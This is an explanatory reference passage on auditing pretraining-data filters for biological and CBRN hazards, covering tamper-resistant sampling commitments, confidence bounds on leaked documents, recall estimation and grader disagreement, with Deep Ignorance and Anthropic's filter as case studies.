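Hidden draws also weaken deterrence. Suppose a developer gains G if its one bad document goes undetected and loses R if the audit catches it. If a single draw has a 10 percent chance of catching the document, the developer has no incentive to cheat only if R is at least 9G. With five hidden draws, R would have to be at least 99,999G.

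The name rule limits such attempts. Before the audit, the auditor fixes a name made up of the developer's signing key, a label and a sequence number. Each server may register only one commitment under that name. The auditor demands receipts from every server on its list, so if at least one server is honest, only one commitment can collect them all.

A developer could still try to abandon a bad draw. The developer sees the beacon value as soon as it is published, before the auditor has any receipt, so it could drop the commitment, blame a server failure and ask to start again under a new name. The auditor therefore asks every server what it has registered under the agreed name. If any server has a commitment signed by the developer, that commitment is the one audited, and the audit fails unless the developer supplies all its receipts and openings. The auditor should accept a new name only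 if every server answers and none lists the old one.

Under this rule, an honest developer can fail the audit because of a fault at one server. Using a later beacon round for the selection would help by giving the commitment more time to arrive.

The rule also fails if the auditor accepts any name the developer offers. Signing keys are free to create, so a developer could register many commitments under different keys. A company that releases models under its own name is easier to hold to one key than an anonymous user would be, but it may prepare corpora for several models. If the agreed name did not specify the model, the company could register several versions of a corpus and later claim it had used the one with the cleanest sample.

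An undated project page for NoCherry, which describes an earlier design, presents repeated draws as a feature. The owner of a single file can commit it repeatedly at a reveal rate of 10 percent, and after 22 commitments the chance that the beacon has selected it at least once is above 90 percent. This suits an owner who opens the file when it is selected, but an owner who wants to keep it closed could discard the selected commitment and show the others. Karamuk and colleagues therefore say that a series of single-item commitments guarantees detection only when the series has a name.

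### Documents that stay closed

The audit works only if every selected document that the developer doesn't open counts as a failure. In the hypothetical kept set of 970 documents, a 10 percent draw picks 97 and includes at least one of the four leaked documents about 34 percent of the time. If the developer could decline to open a leaked document without penalty, the audit would never catch a leak.

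A developer may have a good reason for refusing to show a sampled document, but an auditor cannot tell a good reason from an excuse without seeing the document. Eastlake's procedure for selecting volunteers lets the organizer skip a selected person who proves ineligible and take the next name, which is reasonable when someone else keeps the records that determine eligibility. In a corpus audit, the same rule would let the developer veto documents in its own sample.

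The rule also catches entries that don't correspond to any document. A developer could pad its list with random hashes to make the hazardous share look smaller, but it could not produce documents that match them. If half the entries were fake, about half the sample would fail.

The protocol cannot force anyone to open a document. The NoCherry project page describes revealing as optional, although its checks include whether the owner revealed every selected item. Karamuk and colleagues leave enforcement to whoever runs the audit. An honest developer can avoid most failures by removing, before it commits, any documents it may not be able to show, and by opening the sample promptly. The selection arrives within seconds.

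### What the tests measured

Karamuk and colleagues timed the software on a laptop, using 100,000 items. Hashing the salted items into a commitment took 0.2 seconds. Checking a receipt offline took 0.12 seconds in batch mode and 0.24 seconds in per-item mode.

The other test checked whether servers agree on the sample. It used commitments of only 20 items, three servers on a local testbed and the live beacon, and the researchers staggered the arrivals by up to three seconds. Without an anchor round, the servers never split between two beacon rounds in the 60 trials with no stagger, but they did in all 60 trials with a three-second stagger. Of the 211 trials that split, 208 gave two different samples.

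The tests with the anchor round included 630 trials and 1,890 submissions. The servers accepted 807 submissions, all with the correct beacon round, and no two accepting servers disagreed. The acceptance rate was low mostly because the researchers deliberately delayed submissions by one to six seconds in 420 trials. In the immediate trials, developers' software that also consulted its own clock got 97 percent of its submissions accepted, and all three servers accepted the commitment in 126 of 140 trials. When the software relied on a public relay for the latest beacon round, which was often out of date, all three servers accepted the commitment in only 39 of 70 trials.

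The rule should prevent disagreement by design, so finding none in the test is mainly evidence that the software follows the rule. Acceptance is less certain in practice. Under the name rule, a commitment that reaches only two of three required servers fails the audit, and tests on the local testbed did not cover the delays and clock errors of servers in different countries. Nobody had used the current version in production when the paper appeared. The first planned user is a video benchmark shared by several institutions.

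### Drawing from 375 million documents

NoCherry publishes a flat list of salted hashes, which takes up about 67 bytes per item, or roughly 25 GB for the Deep Ignorance kept set of about 375 million documents. The raw hashes would take up only 12 GB. The difference probably comes from the text format, since a hash written as 64 characters with two quotation marks and a comma takes up exactly 67 bytes.

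The developer would have to deliver this list to every server within two to five seconds, which would take a 40 to 100 gigabit-per-second connection to each one. Each receipt contains the commitment, so every server would also send 25 GB back. Karamuk and colleagues identify the commitment's size as the obstacle to scaling and leave a Merkle variant of batch mode to future work.

In such a variant, the developer would register only the root, the document count and the audit's settings, a few hundred bytes in all. The beacon would pick positions in the list, and the developer would open each document with at most 29 sibling hashes. Batch mode suits a tree because the seed and the count determine the positions. Per-item mode would still need every salted hash, and at the speed the researchers measured, checking a receipt would take about 15 minutes.

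The way the protocol sets the sample size would also need changing for a corpus. The developer states the reveal rate in whole parts per million. For the Deep Ignorance kept set, one part per million selects 376 documents, two select 751 and three select 1,127, so an auditor could not request exactly 1,000. Stating the sample size directly would be simpler.

The beacon value is also too short to produce every possible sample. It has 256 bits, while identifying one sample of 1,000 documents out of 375 million takes about 20,000, so most samples can never be drawn. In practice this does no harm as long as the output of HMAC looks random to a developer that fixed its list before the beacon value existed, an assumption Karamuk and colleagues state explicitly.

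A Merkle variant would also make hidden attempts much easier. To get a new root, the developer would change one document's salt and recompute about 30 hashes, then register a few hundred bytes instead of 25 GB. If 0.4 percent of the kept set is hazardous, a fair draw of 1,000 documents has about a 1.8 percent chance of containing no hazardous ones. With 100 hidden draws, the developer would have about an 84 percent chance of getting at least one clean sample. An audit that used Merkle roots without a rule on names would offer little protection from a determined developer.

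A large corpus does not in itself require a large sample. Lindeman and Stark (2012) calculated that auditors could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California by reading about 97 of 13.7 million ballots, because the required number depends mainly on the margin of victory. A hazard audit looks for rare documents instead of a majority, so it needs a larger sample. An election audit can also expand to a full hand count if the sample raises doubts. A hazard audit lacks that safeguard, since reading the Deep Ignorance kept set at one minute per document would take one person about 3,100 working years.

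### Documents missing from the list

A fair draw provides evidence only about the committed documents. Karamuk and colleagues leave it to procedures outside the protocol to show that the list is complete.

Election officials address this problem with a separate compliance audit, which looks for evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots. Without convincing evidence, Lindeman and Stark wrote, a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater". The Colorado Secretary of State requires counties to keep the ballot manifest independently of the voting system, store ballots in sealed containers and record who has handled them. Election auditors check the seals against those records before taking out a ballot. Counties that compare ballots with machine records must also confirm that the two totals match.

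A pretraining corpus has no independent custodian. The developer collects the documents, numbers them and writes the list, so it could leave out a whole folder without any sign of tampering.

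## What a random sample reveals about the Deep Ignorance filter

A fair draw gives the auditor documents that neither party chose, but how much the auditor can learn about a filter from them depends on how rare hazardous text is. The Deep Ignorance filter is a good test case because O'Brien and colleagues published its design and test results. The calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named, and they assume that the auditor never misjudges a document.

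### The filter and its measured recall

Deep Ignorance filtered for what it calls proxy knowledge, meaning biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats, such as techniques for modifying viruses. It did not filter for weapons instructions. A document counts as hazardous for this filter if it contains proxy knowledge. The reference point was WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of such knowledge, which comes with 24,453 scientific papers labelled as containing it.

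The main part of the filter is a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the papers and checked that each was relevant to biological risk on its own. The researchers then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. The list includes "filoviruses" and "viral evolution" but also "bioinformatics".

The filter searches every document for these terms and keeps any document with fewer than two. Documents with two or more go to ModernBERT, a small classifier that the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents, which either keeps or rejects them. The classifier is optional, and the strong filter removes every document with two or more terms without using it. This removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and did little harm to the models' general test scores. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues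 concluded that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much.

The researchers then tested the blocklist on documents that they had not used to build it.

| Test set | Hazardous documents | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and rewritten papers | 9,782 | 98.02% | 58.28% |
| The same, plus labelled web pages | 10,809 | 98.21% | 44.02% |

The rewritten papers are lecture transcripts, exams and articles that a smaller Llama model produced so that the test would include more than journal prose. The web pages came from DCLM, and Llama 3.3 70B labelled them.

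The 98.21 percent recall is not evidence that the blocklist works on web text, because the researchers took the web pages only from those that the blocklist had already flagged. The published figures are consistent with the blocklist missing none of these pages. A recall of 98.02 percent on 9,782 documents means about 194 misses. If the 1,027 hazardous web pages added no misses, recall on the larger set of 10,809 documents would be 98.21 percent, exactly the reported figure.

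The measured recall therefore applies to scientific papers and rewrites of them. The blocklist could do worse on ordinary web text because its terms come from papers in the same collection as the test set. A forum post might explain a technique in plain words or misspell its name, and a short post might contain only one listed term. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their labelled data are almost all scientific papers and that a filter trained on them may struggle with other text.

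Lawyers have learned to distrust keyword searches for similar reasons. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant ones. On average, they had found 20 percent. Their precision was 79 percent, and Grossman and Cormack warn that people often mistake high precision for a sign of high recall. The Deep Ignorance blocklist is much broader than a lawyer's search and produces far more false alarms, so it probably misses less, but O'Brien and colleagues did not measure its recall on web text.

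### What a clean sample rules out

A random sample of the kept set can test this directly, since it consists of the documents that the filter let through. Suppose a share p of the kept set is hazardous. One random document is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n random documents are all harmless with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

An auditor who finds no hazardous documents can ask how large p could be before such a result became surprising. Setting the probability to 5 percent and solving for p gives

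p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

When all n draws in a random sample are clean, the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound on the hazardous share of the kept set at about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. With 3,000 clean draws, the bound is 0.1 percent. If more than 0.1 percent of the kept set were hazardous, fewer than 5 percent of samples this size would be clean.

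A bound of 0.1 percent still allows about 375,000 leaked documents in the Deep Ignorance kept set. To establish that bound, the auditor would have spent about 50 hours reading, at one minute per document.

The formula assumes that the auditor could draw the same document twice. A real draw would not repeat documents, so the exact bound is slightly tighter, but the difference is negligible because the sample is such a small part of the corpus.

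Grossman and Cormack use the same reasoning for legal documents and report that 1,600 clean draws bound the share at 0.23 percent. This is higher than the 0.19 percent given by the rule of three because they use a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at the upper end instead of 5 percent. They also criticize a common belief among lawyers that a sample of about 2,400 documents estimates any quantity to within 2 percent. The margin is 2 percent of the whole collection, which would be about 7.5 million documents for the Deep Ignorance kept set.

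### Why a clean sample does not measure recall

Litigation has a close equivalent of the kept-set sample. A party that must hand over relevant emails searches its files, and the other side may doubt that the search was thorough. In elusion testing, the party reads a random sample of the documents it did not hand over. The elusion rate is the share of the sample that is relevant. The law firm Sidley describes a patent case over a cooling fan worn around the neck, in which a special master, appointed to manage a bitter dispute over email, worked with the parties on an order that required the plaintiff to carry out this test.

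Grossman and Cormack write, "By itself, elusion conveys no useful information." If 1 percent of a collection is relevant, a search that finds nothing still has an elusion rate of only 1 percent.

A hazard audit has the same problem, which is why the auditor also needs a sample of the removed set.

Reading only the removed set is not enough either. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that an auditor who reads only documents the filter selected cannot put any useful limit on what it missed, because whatever the auditor finds, every unread document could still be hazardous. A developer therefore cannot show how much the filter leaked by giving an auditor a removed set full of dangerous pages.

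Their solution combines the two samples:

recall ≥ L / (L + U).

L is a lower bound on the number of hazardous documents in the removed set, and U is an upper bound on the number leaked. If each bound has a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, the resulting lower bound on recall holds with at least 95 percent confidence. In one example, a filter flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. An auditor reads 300 unflagged sentences and finds none relevant, then reads 500 flagged ones and finds 100 relevant. From these 800 readings, the auditor can certify a recall of at least 85.3 percent.

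Deep Ignorance has already done close to half of this work. It used Llama to label about 75,000 of the web pages that the blocklist flagged, and 8,538 of them, or 11.4 percent, were labelled hazardous. If those pages are representative and the labels are correct, the strong filter removed about 3.9 million hazardous documents. A sample of 3,000 kept documents with no hazardous ones among them would then certify a recall of at least 89 percent. The audit still lacks any sample of web pages with fewer than two listed terms.

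### How the base rate changes the answer

That result looks good because proxy knowledge is fairly common. If 11.4 percent of the removed documents were hazardous, those hazardous documents made up about 0.96 percent of the corpus. Another version of the filter, which used the classifier with a threshold of 0.5, removed a similar share, 0.94 percent of pretraining documents. Both figures depend on automatic labels, and neither covers pages with fewer than two listed terms, but a base rate of about 1 percent is still a reasonable assumption for proxy knowledge.

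A developer worried about actual weapons guidance would use much narrower criteria, so the base rate of hazardous documents would be much lower. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the unfiltered corpus would contain about 41,000 hazardous documents. If the filter caught none of them and removed 34.5 million harmless documents instead, about 0.011 percent of the remaining documents would be hazardous, and a random sample of 3,000 would include no hazardous documents 72 percent of the time. A clean sample would therefore be only weak evidence that the filter worked.

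Sampling the removed set as well would not fix the calculation. Even if the filter's true recall were 98 percent, only about one in 860 removed documents would be hazardous, so an auditor who read 1,000 of them might find one. With that one find and a sample of 3,000 kept documents containing no hazardous ones, the auditor could certify only that recall is at least 0.2 percent.

The sample sizes that would work follow from the same formula. If b is the base rate and r is the recall, the hazardous share of the kept set is

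p = b(1 − r) / 0.916,

where 0.916 is the share of documents that the strong filter kept. The auditor needs about 3/p clean draws to rule out a recall below r. The table assumes that the auditor somehow knows the base rate, and the base rates in it are assumptions, not measurements.

| Assumed base rate | Hazardous documents in the corpus | Chance that 3,000 draws are clean if the filter caught none | Clean draws to rule out recall below 50% | Below 90% | Below 98% |
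|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.1 million | almost zero | 548 | 2,740 | 13,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 410,000 | 3.8% | 5,490 | 27,400 | 137,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 41,000 | 72% | 54,900 | 274,000 | 1.37 million |

At one minute per document, one person would need more than two working years to review 274,000 documents and about eleven to review 1.37 million. Either audit would also pass only if every sampled document were harmless. A filter with a true recall of exactly 90 percent would fail the 274,000-document test 95 percent of the time, so a developer would need a filter with recall well above the level it hoped to certify.

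A cleverer way of choosing documents can't avoid most of this cost. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid audit able to rule out m leaked documents must read, on average, at least

(1 − β − δ) N / m

documents from a clean kept set of size N. Here δ is the largest acceptable chance of passing a set with m or more leaks, and β is the largest acceptable chance of failing a set with none.

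The proof compares a clean kept set with the same set after m hazardous documents are hidden at random positions. An auditor who reads too few documents will usually miss all the hazardous ones and reach the same verdict in both cases. This holds even if the auditor chooses what to read next based on earlier findings, and even if it reads the whole removed set. For 4,100 leaks in the Deep Ignorance kept set, with both error rates at 5 percent, an auditor must read at least about 82,000 documents. Simple random sampling needs a little over three times as many.

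### When the sample contains hazardous documents

A real sample may contain hazardous documents, and then the rule of three no longer applies. The usual replacement is the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934. If the auditor finds k hazardous documents in n draws, the upper bound is the largest hazardous share at which a result of k or fewer would still occur at least 5 percent of the time. With k = 0, the method reduces to the formula for a clean sample.

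| Hazardous documents in 3,000 draws | Upper bound on the hazardous share | Leaked documents at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | 375,000 |
| 1 | 0.158% | 593,000 |
| 2 | 0.210% | 787,000 |
| 3 | 0.258% | 970,000 |

Finding a single hazardous document in the sample raises the bound by more than half and proves that the filter lets some through. No number of clean draws could rule that out.

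"Exact" here means that the interval uses exact binomial probabilities and its error rate never exceeds the stated level, though it can be wider than necessary. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studies approximate intervals for recall, which can come closer to the stated confidence level on average but don't guarantee it in every case. An auditor checking a safety claim has good reason to accept the wider interval, because an error would mean certifying a filter that leaks more than the stated bound.

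The guarantee also requires the auditor to fix the sample size, or a rule for extending it, before reading anything. An auditor who stops whenever the running total looks good will pass bad filters more than 5 percent of the time. If the developer adds terms from a leaked document to the blocklist and reruns the filter, the old sample cannot certify the new filter, because the developer has fitted the filter to that sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require fresh documents for each new round. With a committed corpus, the developer would also have to publish new roots before the next draw.

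### Reading more where leaks are likely

Leaked documents are probably not spread evenly through the kept set. A page with one blocklist term is more likely to be a leak than a recipe with none. An auditor can therefore divide the kept set into strata by a risk score and sample the riskier strata more heavily. The estimate for the whole set is the average of the strata's results, weighted by their sizes. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act (2023)*, which proposes this method for online platforms, explains that a weak classifier makes the estimate less precise for the same number of samples but does not bias it, because a human still judges each sampled item.

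Suppose 1 in 10,000 documents should have been removed and the filter caught 90 percent of those, so about 4,100 leaked through. Suppose an independent classifier ranks the kept documents by risk and puts 90 percent of the leaked ones in the top 1 percent. An auditor who randomly draws 2,000 documents from that top 1 percent and 1,000 from the rest has at least an 86 percent chance of finding a leaked document. A simple random sample of 3,000 kept documents has about a 3 percent chance.

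Stratified sampling loses its advantage if the sample comes back clean. Only 1,000 clean draws would then cover 99 percent of the kept set, so the combined bound would be about 1.4 million leaked documents, compared with 375,000 for a simple random sample of the same size. Stratified sampling is much better at exposing a bad filter, but certifying a good one would take many more draws unless the auditor assumes that low-scoring documents are safe. That assumption is risky because the leaks that matter most may be the ones that no classifier recognizes.

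The low-risk stratum needs a floor, a minimum number of draws that the auditor never cuts. Importance sampling, an alternative method, selects each document with a probability that depends on its score, then divides each result by that probability to correct for the uneven selection. A hazardous document with a very low score would rarely be drawn but would count heavily when it was. If its probability were zero, the audit could never detect it. A floor keeps such leaks detectable and limits how far a single document can swing the estimate.

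*Needle in a Haystack* (2020), a paper on evaluating classifiers when one class is rare, describes importance sampling as more effective than stratification. The two can also be combined. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, compared the combination with simple random sampling on six datasets. On a set of handwritten digits where the classifier misread about 1 percent of images, the combination had about one-ninth the mean squared error of a random sample of 100. On breast-cancer data, misleading scores made importance sampling alone slightly worse than random sampling, while the combination did better. On another digit dataset, importance sampling alone beat the combination. The lowest classifier error rate tested was 0.44 percent, roughly 400 times the leaked share in the example above, so the gains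 may not carry over to that case.

Scoring the whole kept set would take little computation compared with training. Running ModernBERT on the flagged 8.42 percent of pretraining documents took 6.92 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. If document lengths were similar, running it on the entire pretraining corpus would take about twelve times as many, or roughly 2.6 percent of the computation used to train one model.

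The auditor should prefer a classifier that differs from the developer's filter, because the filter has already classified every leaked document as harmless. The developer would have to commit to the scores and to the number of documents in each stratum before the draw. The developer could still move a leaked document into the thinly sampled stratum by giving it a falsely low score, so the auditor should recompute the score of every document it opens.

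### Weighting documents by length

Counting documents gives a short comment the same weight as a long manual, although the manual gives the model far more text to learn from. An auditor who wants to measure the amount of hazardous text can instead select documents with probability proportional to their length in tokens. A document of 12,200 tokens, ten times the Deep Ignorance average, would be ten times as likely to be drawn as an average one.

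Social platforms measure harmful content in a similar way. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of views that go to policy-violating content, sampling more heavily from content that has many views or a high risk score. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) samples in proportion to size and uses Hansen and Hurwitz's 1943 estimator, which divides each sampled value by the probability of selecting it.

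Let T be the number of tokens in the kept set and t the length of a hazardous document. The document's probability of selection on each draw is t/T, so each time it is drawn it contributes t ÷ (t/T) = T to the average over draws, whatever its length. If k of n draws are hazardous, the estimated number of hazardous tokens is T × k/n. The share k/n follows the same binomial formula as before, so the rule of three and the exact interval still apply, but now to tokens.

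The Deep Ignorance kept set has around 458 billion tokens if the removed documents were of average length. If a token-weighted sample of 3,000 contained no hazardous text, the upper bound on hazardous text in the kept set would be about 460 million tokens. That is more than the 300 million tokens of biothreat text that O'Brien and colleagues used to try to retrain their filtered models, though the bound doesn't show how much leaked text a model can tolerate.

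Drawing documents by token requires the developer to commit to every document's length. One way is to store a token total in each node of the Merkle tree, so that the root fixes the total for the whole corpus. The beacon would then pick a token number, and the developer would open the document containing that token. A developer could try to hide a long hazardous document by recording its length as one token. The auditor would notice this only on opening that document, which the token draw would be very unlikely to select, so a smaller draw that ignores length is a useful check.

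### Planting known hazardous documents

All of these methods take a lot of work because the auditor must search for rare documents. An auditor who already has some hazardous documents can add them to the unfiltered corpus and count how many the filter catches. This measures recall directly, whatever the base rate. According to Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, if the filter misses none of them, 29 documents are enough to show a recall of at least 90 percent at 95 percent confidence, 149 to show at least 98 percent, and 299 to show at least 99 percent. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the random sample needed 1.37 million clean draws to show 98 percent recall.

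The audit would need to run in a strict order. The auditor first mixes the hazardous documents with harmless ones, so that the developer cannot recognize them, and adds them all to the corpus. The developer then runs the filter and publishes the roots of the kept and removed sets. The auditor reveals the list of planted documents only after the roots are published, and the developer opens each one in one tree or the other. The developer must remove any planted hazardous documents that the filter missed from the kept set before training, and publish a new root. Otherwise the audit would add hazardous text to the model's training data.

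If a filter judges each document on its own, as the blocklist does, the auditor could avoid this risk by running a committed copy of the filter on its documents separately. This would test the filter's code but would not show that the developer had applied it to the whole corpus.

Finding documents that represent the hazardous text in the corpus is difficult. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantee holds only if the known documents are a random sample of all hazardous ones. They point out that documents found by reviewing what the filter selected do not qualify, and the labelled web pages in the Deep Ignorance test were found this way. An auditor who finds hazardous pages with a search engine may have a similar problem, because pages that are easy to find by searching for technical terms are also easy for a blocklist to catch.

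The Deep Ignorance test on papers was in effect a large test with known documents. The filter missed about 194 of the 9,782, so the exact interval would put recall at 97.8 percent or higher. The uncertainty is a little greater than this interval reflects because three rewrites of the same paper are not independent. Even so, testing more papers would add little, while testing a few hundred hazardous web pages found without using the blocklist would be much more informative.

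An auditor can partly make up for a narrow collection by altering its documents. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe stress tests that generate variants of each hazardous document, such as paraphrases, misspellings or scanning errors, and count a failure if any variant gets past the filter. With 300 documents and no failures, the failure rate is at most 1.22 percent at 97.5 percent confidence, but only for the kinds of alteration the auditor declared in advance. Misspellings would be a natural choice for testing the Deep Ignorance blocklist, since a misspelled term no longer matches the list, although a long paper with dozens of listed terms would still be caught. The Deep Ignorance researchers ran a test of this kind when they rewrote papers as lectures, exams and articles, but the published recall combines the rewrites with the original papers, so it does not show whether the rewrites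 got past the filter more often.

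## Deciding what counts as hazardous: Anthropic's CBRN filter

The sample sizes for the Deep Ignorance filter assume that the auditor never misjudges a document. Real graders make mistakes, and they need a written definition of "hazardous." Anthropic's experiment on filtering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material out of pretraining data shows how much grading errors and the definition matter. The filter got worse when the researchers added the classifier that had scored best in their tests.

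### How Anthropic chose its filter

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. Of the six scoring methods they compared, the two most successful used a constitution, a written description of the content to flag. One was a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, and the other was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, prompted to flag whatever violated the constitution. Another method flagged any document that a model trained on harmful CBRN text predicted much better than an ordinary model did. The method that needed the least compute searched for names from a list.

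The researchers had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A version of it without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, the weapons-knowledge test whose biology part served Deep Ignorance. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

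F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The prompted classifier scored 0.96 and the fine-tuned one 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers ran the fine-tuned classifier on everything and tried adding the prompted one as a second step. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data.

Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. They also suggest that harm may be too nuanced to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from labelled examples. The test may also have favoured the prompted classifier, because the same model had written the test documents.

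They therefore used the fine-tuned classifier alone. At their chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent (each ±0.4 points). Random guessing would score 25 percent, so the model's lead over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on harmless tasks did not drop significantly.

This is good evidence that the filter removed relevant text, but it does not measure the filter's recall, because a test score need not fall in proportion to the hazardous documents removed. The researchers also read some flagged documents and found that they matched the intended content, which was a check on precision rather than recall.

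A classifier with a high F1 score on a test set can also have poor precision on a corpus where hazardous documents are much rarer. If half the test documents were harmful and the fine-tuned classifier's precision and recall were both 94 percent, it would have wrongly flagged 6 percent of the harmless documents. With the same error rates on a corpus where one document in 1,000 is hazardous, only about 1.5 percent of the documents it flagged would be hazardous.

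### What the criteria have to settle

Under the international standard ISAE 3000, the criteria an auditor checks against must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, according to the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). Reliable criteria lead similarly qualified people to reasonably consistent results. For vague laws, ICAEW suggests asking whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both comply. A rule against "harmful content" fails this test because one developer could keep detailed papers on growing pathogens, another could remove them, and both could claim to comply.

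Whether a page counts as hazardous depends on the developer's criteria. Deep Ignorance targeted proxy knowledge, so a lecture on modifying viruses would count as hazardous. Anthropic's experiment targeted information about weapons, so its filter might keep the same lecture. The two filters' recall figures would not be comparable even if both developers published them.

The criteria also need to specify whether they apply to documents, sentences or tokens. Chen and colleagues removed whole documents. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that puts a marker before hazardous sentences and leaves them in the training data, while *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens. If a 300-page manual contains one dangerous paragraph, an auditor needs to know whether the whole manual counts as a leak.

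The developer should settle all this in the criteria it declares before the draw, and publish a hash of those criteria with the Merkle roots.

### When experts disagree

Even careful criteria leave room for disagreement, because much of the relevant text is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate science and misuse. *Mark, Don't Erase* points out that hazardous and benign knowledge in these fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures.

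*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025) reports a study in which 18 experienced reviewers each assessed up to four real student projects, using questions adapted from US government guidance. On two projects, their risk ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Two randomly chosen experts agreed on only about 60 percent of decisions about which safeguards to recommend. The experts' estimates of the share of synthetic biology research that could be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3 to 100 percent, although they were all given the same official definition.

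The study probably overstates the disagreement an auditor would face, because the researchers chose borderline projects and the reviewers worked alone and could not ask for more information. But borderline documents are also the ones most likely to get past a filter.

Small panels can miss a minority view. Two of the eight experts who judged a project on insect vectors would have insisted on stopping it or seriously considered doing so. If a quarter of all experts think this way, a random panel of five would include none of them 24 percent of the time.

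Annotators seem to agree more when the question is better defined. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), three annotators scored dual-use cybersecurity items in bands, and pairs of them chose the same band only 52.5 percent of the time. In *BioDisclose* (2026), annotators sorted biomedical answers into four levels by how much they disclosed. Their agreement was 0.932 by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and the comparable figure for *CyberDualEval* was about 0.65. The subjects differ, so the rubric may not explain the whole gap, but whether a text gives a usable procedure is a more definite question than how risky it is. *SciHazard* (2026), which also grades scientific texts for harm, required experts to name the missing steps and practical bottlenecks that would stop someone from carrying out a procedure.

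Disagreement among experts can change an audit's result considerably. Suppose experts disagree about three documents in a sample of 3,000 and the rest are clearly harmless. Counting all three as hazardous instead of harmless raises the upper bound on the hazardous share of the kept set from 0.100 to 0.258 percent. The developer and auditor should agree beforehand whether classifying a document as hazardous takes one expert's vote or a majority, and the auditor should report both bounds.

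### Hazards spread over several documents

Several documents may each be harmless but together supply a hazardous method. Governments have long recognised this problem with secrets. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it revealed a sensitive connection that the separate items did not.

Language models can make such connections. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that a model fine-tuned on documents giving only the distances between an unnamed city and other known cities could then say that the city was Paris. Hints in a pretraining corpus would be far more diluted, so the experiment shows that the risk is possible but not how common it is.

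A random sample is very unlikely to reveal documents that are dangerous only in combination. If ten documents in the set kept by the Deep Ignorance filter were dangerous only together, a sample of 3,000 from that set would have about three chances in a billion of containing even two of them. Even then, an auditor would have no reason to connect the two. The filtering criteria can partly compensate by treating each component as hazardous, as a proxy-knowledge standard does, but this also removes more harmless text. Testing the finished model is another safeguard, since the model may have combined the pieces itself.

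### Choosing a grader

The developer's own classifier cannot grade the kept set, because it has already passed every document there. A different company's AI model is better, but it may miss the same documents as the filter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors. Sharing a developer made only a small difference on this test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

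Adding more AI graders helps less than it appears to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Human experts therefore need to check at least part of an AI grader's work, including documents it did not flag.

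### Correcting for grader error

An auditor who knows how often a grader errs can correct the result. Sensitivity, written Se, is the probability that the grader flags a hazardous document, and specificity, Sp, is the probability that it passes a harmless one. If p is the true hazardous share, the share of documents flagged, q, should be

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p).

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening:

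p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

The following example is this reference's own. An auditor draws 30,000 documents from a kept set in which one document in 100,000 is hazardous. The grader catches every hazardous document and has a specificity of 99.9 percent. The sample should contain 0.3 hazardous documents, but the grader should also wrongly flag about 30 harmless ones. The expected flagged share is 0.101 percent, roughly 100 times the true rate. The formula removes the excess:

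p = (0.00101 + 0.999 − 1) / (1 + 0.999 − 1) ≈ 0.00001.

This estimate is right on average, but a single audit could be far off because the number of false flags varies by chance. With 25 flags, the estimate is −0.017 percent, which is impossible because a rate can't be negative. With 36, it is 0.020 percent, or 20 times the true rate. A little under half of such audits would produce a negative estimate.

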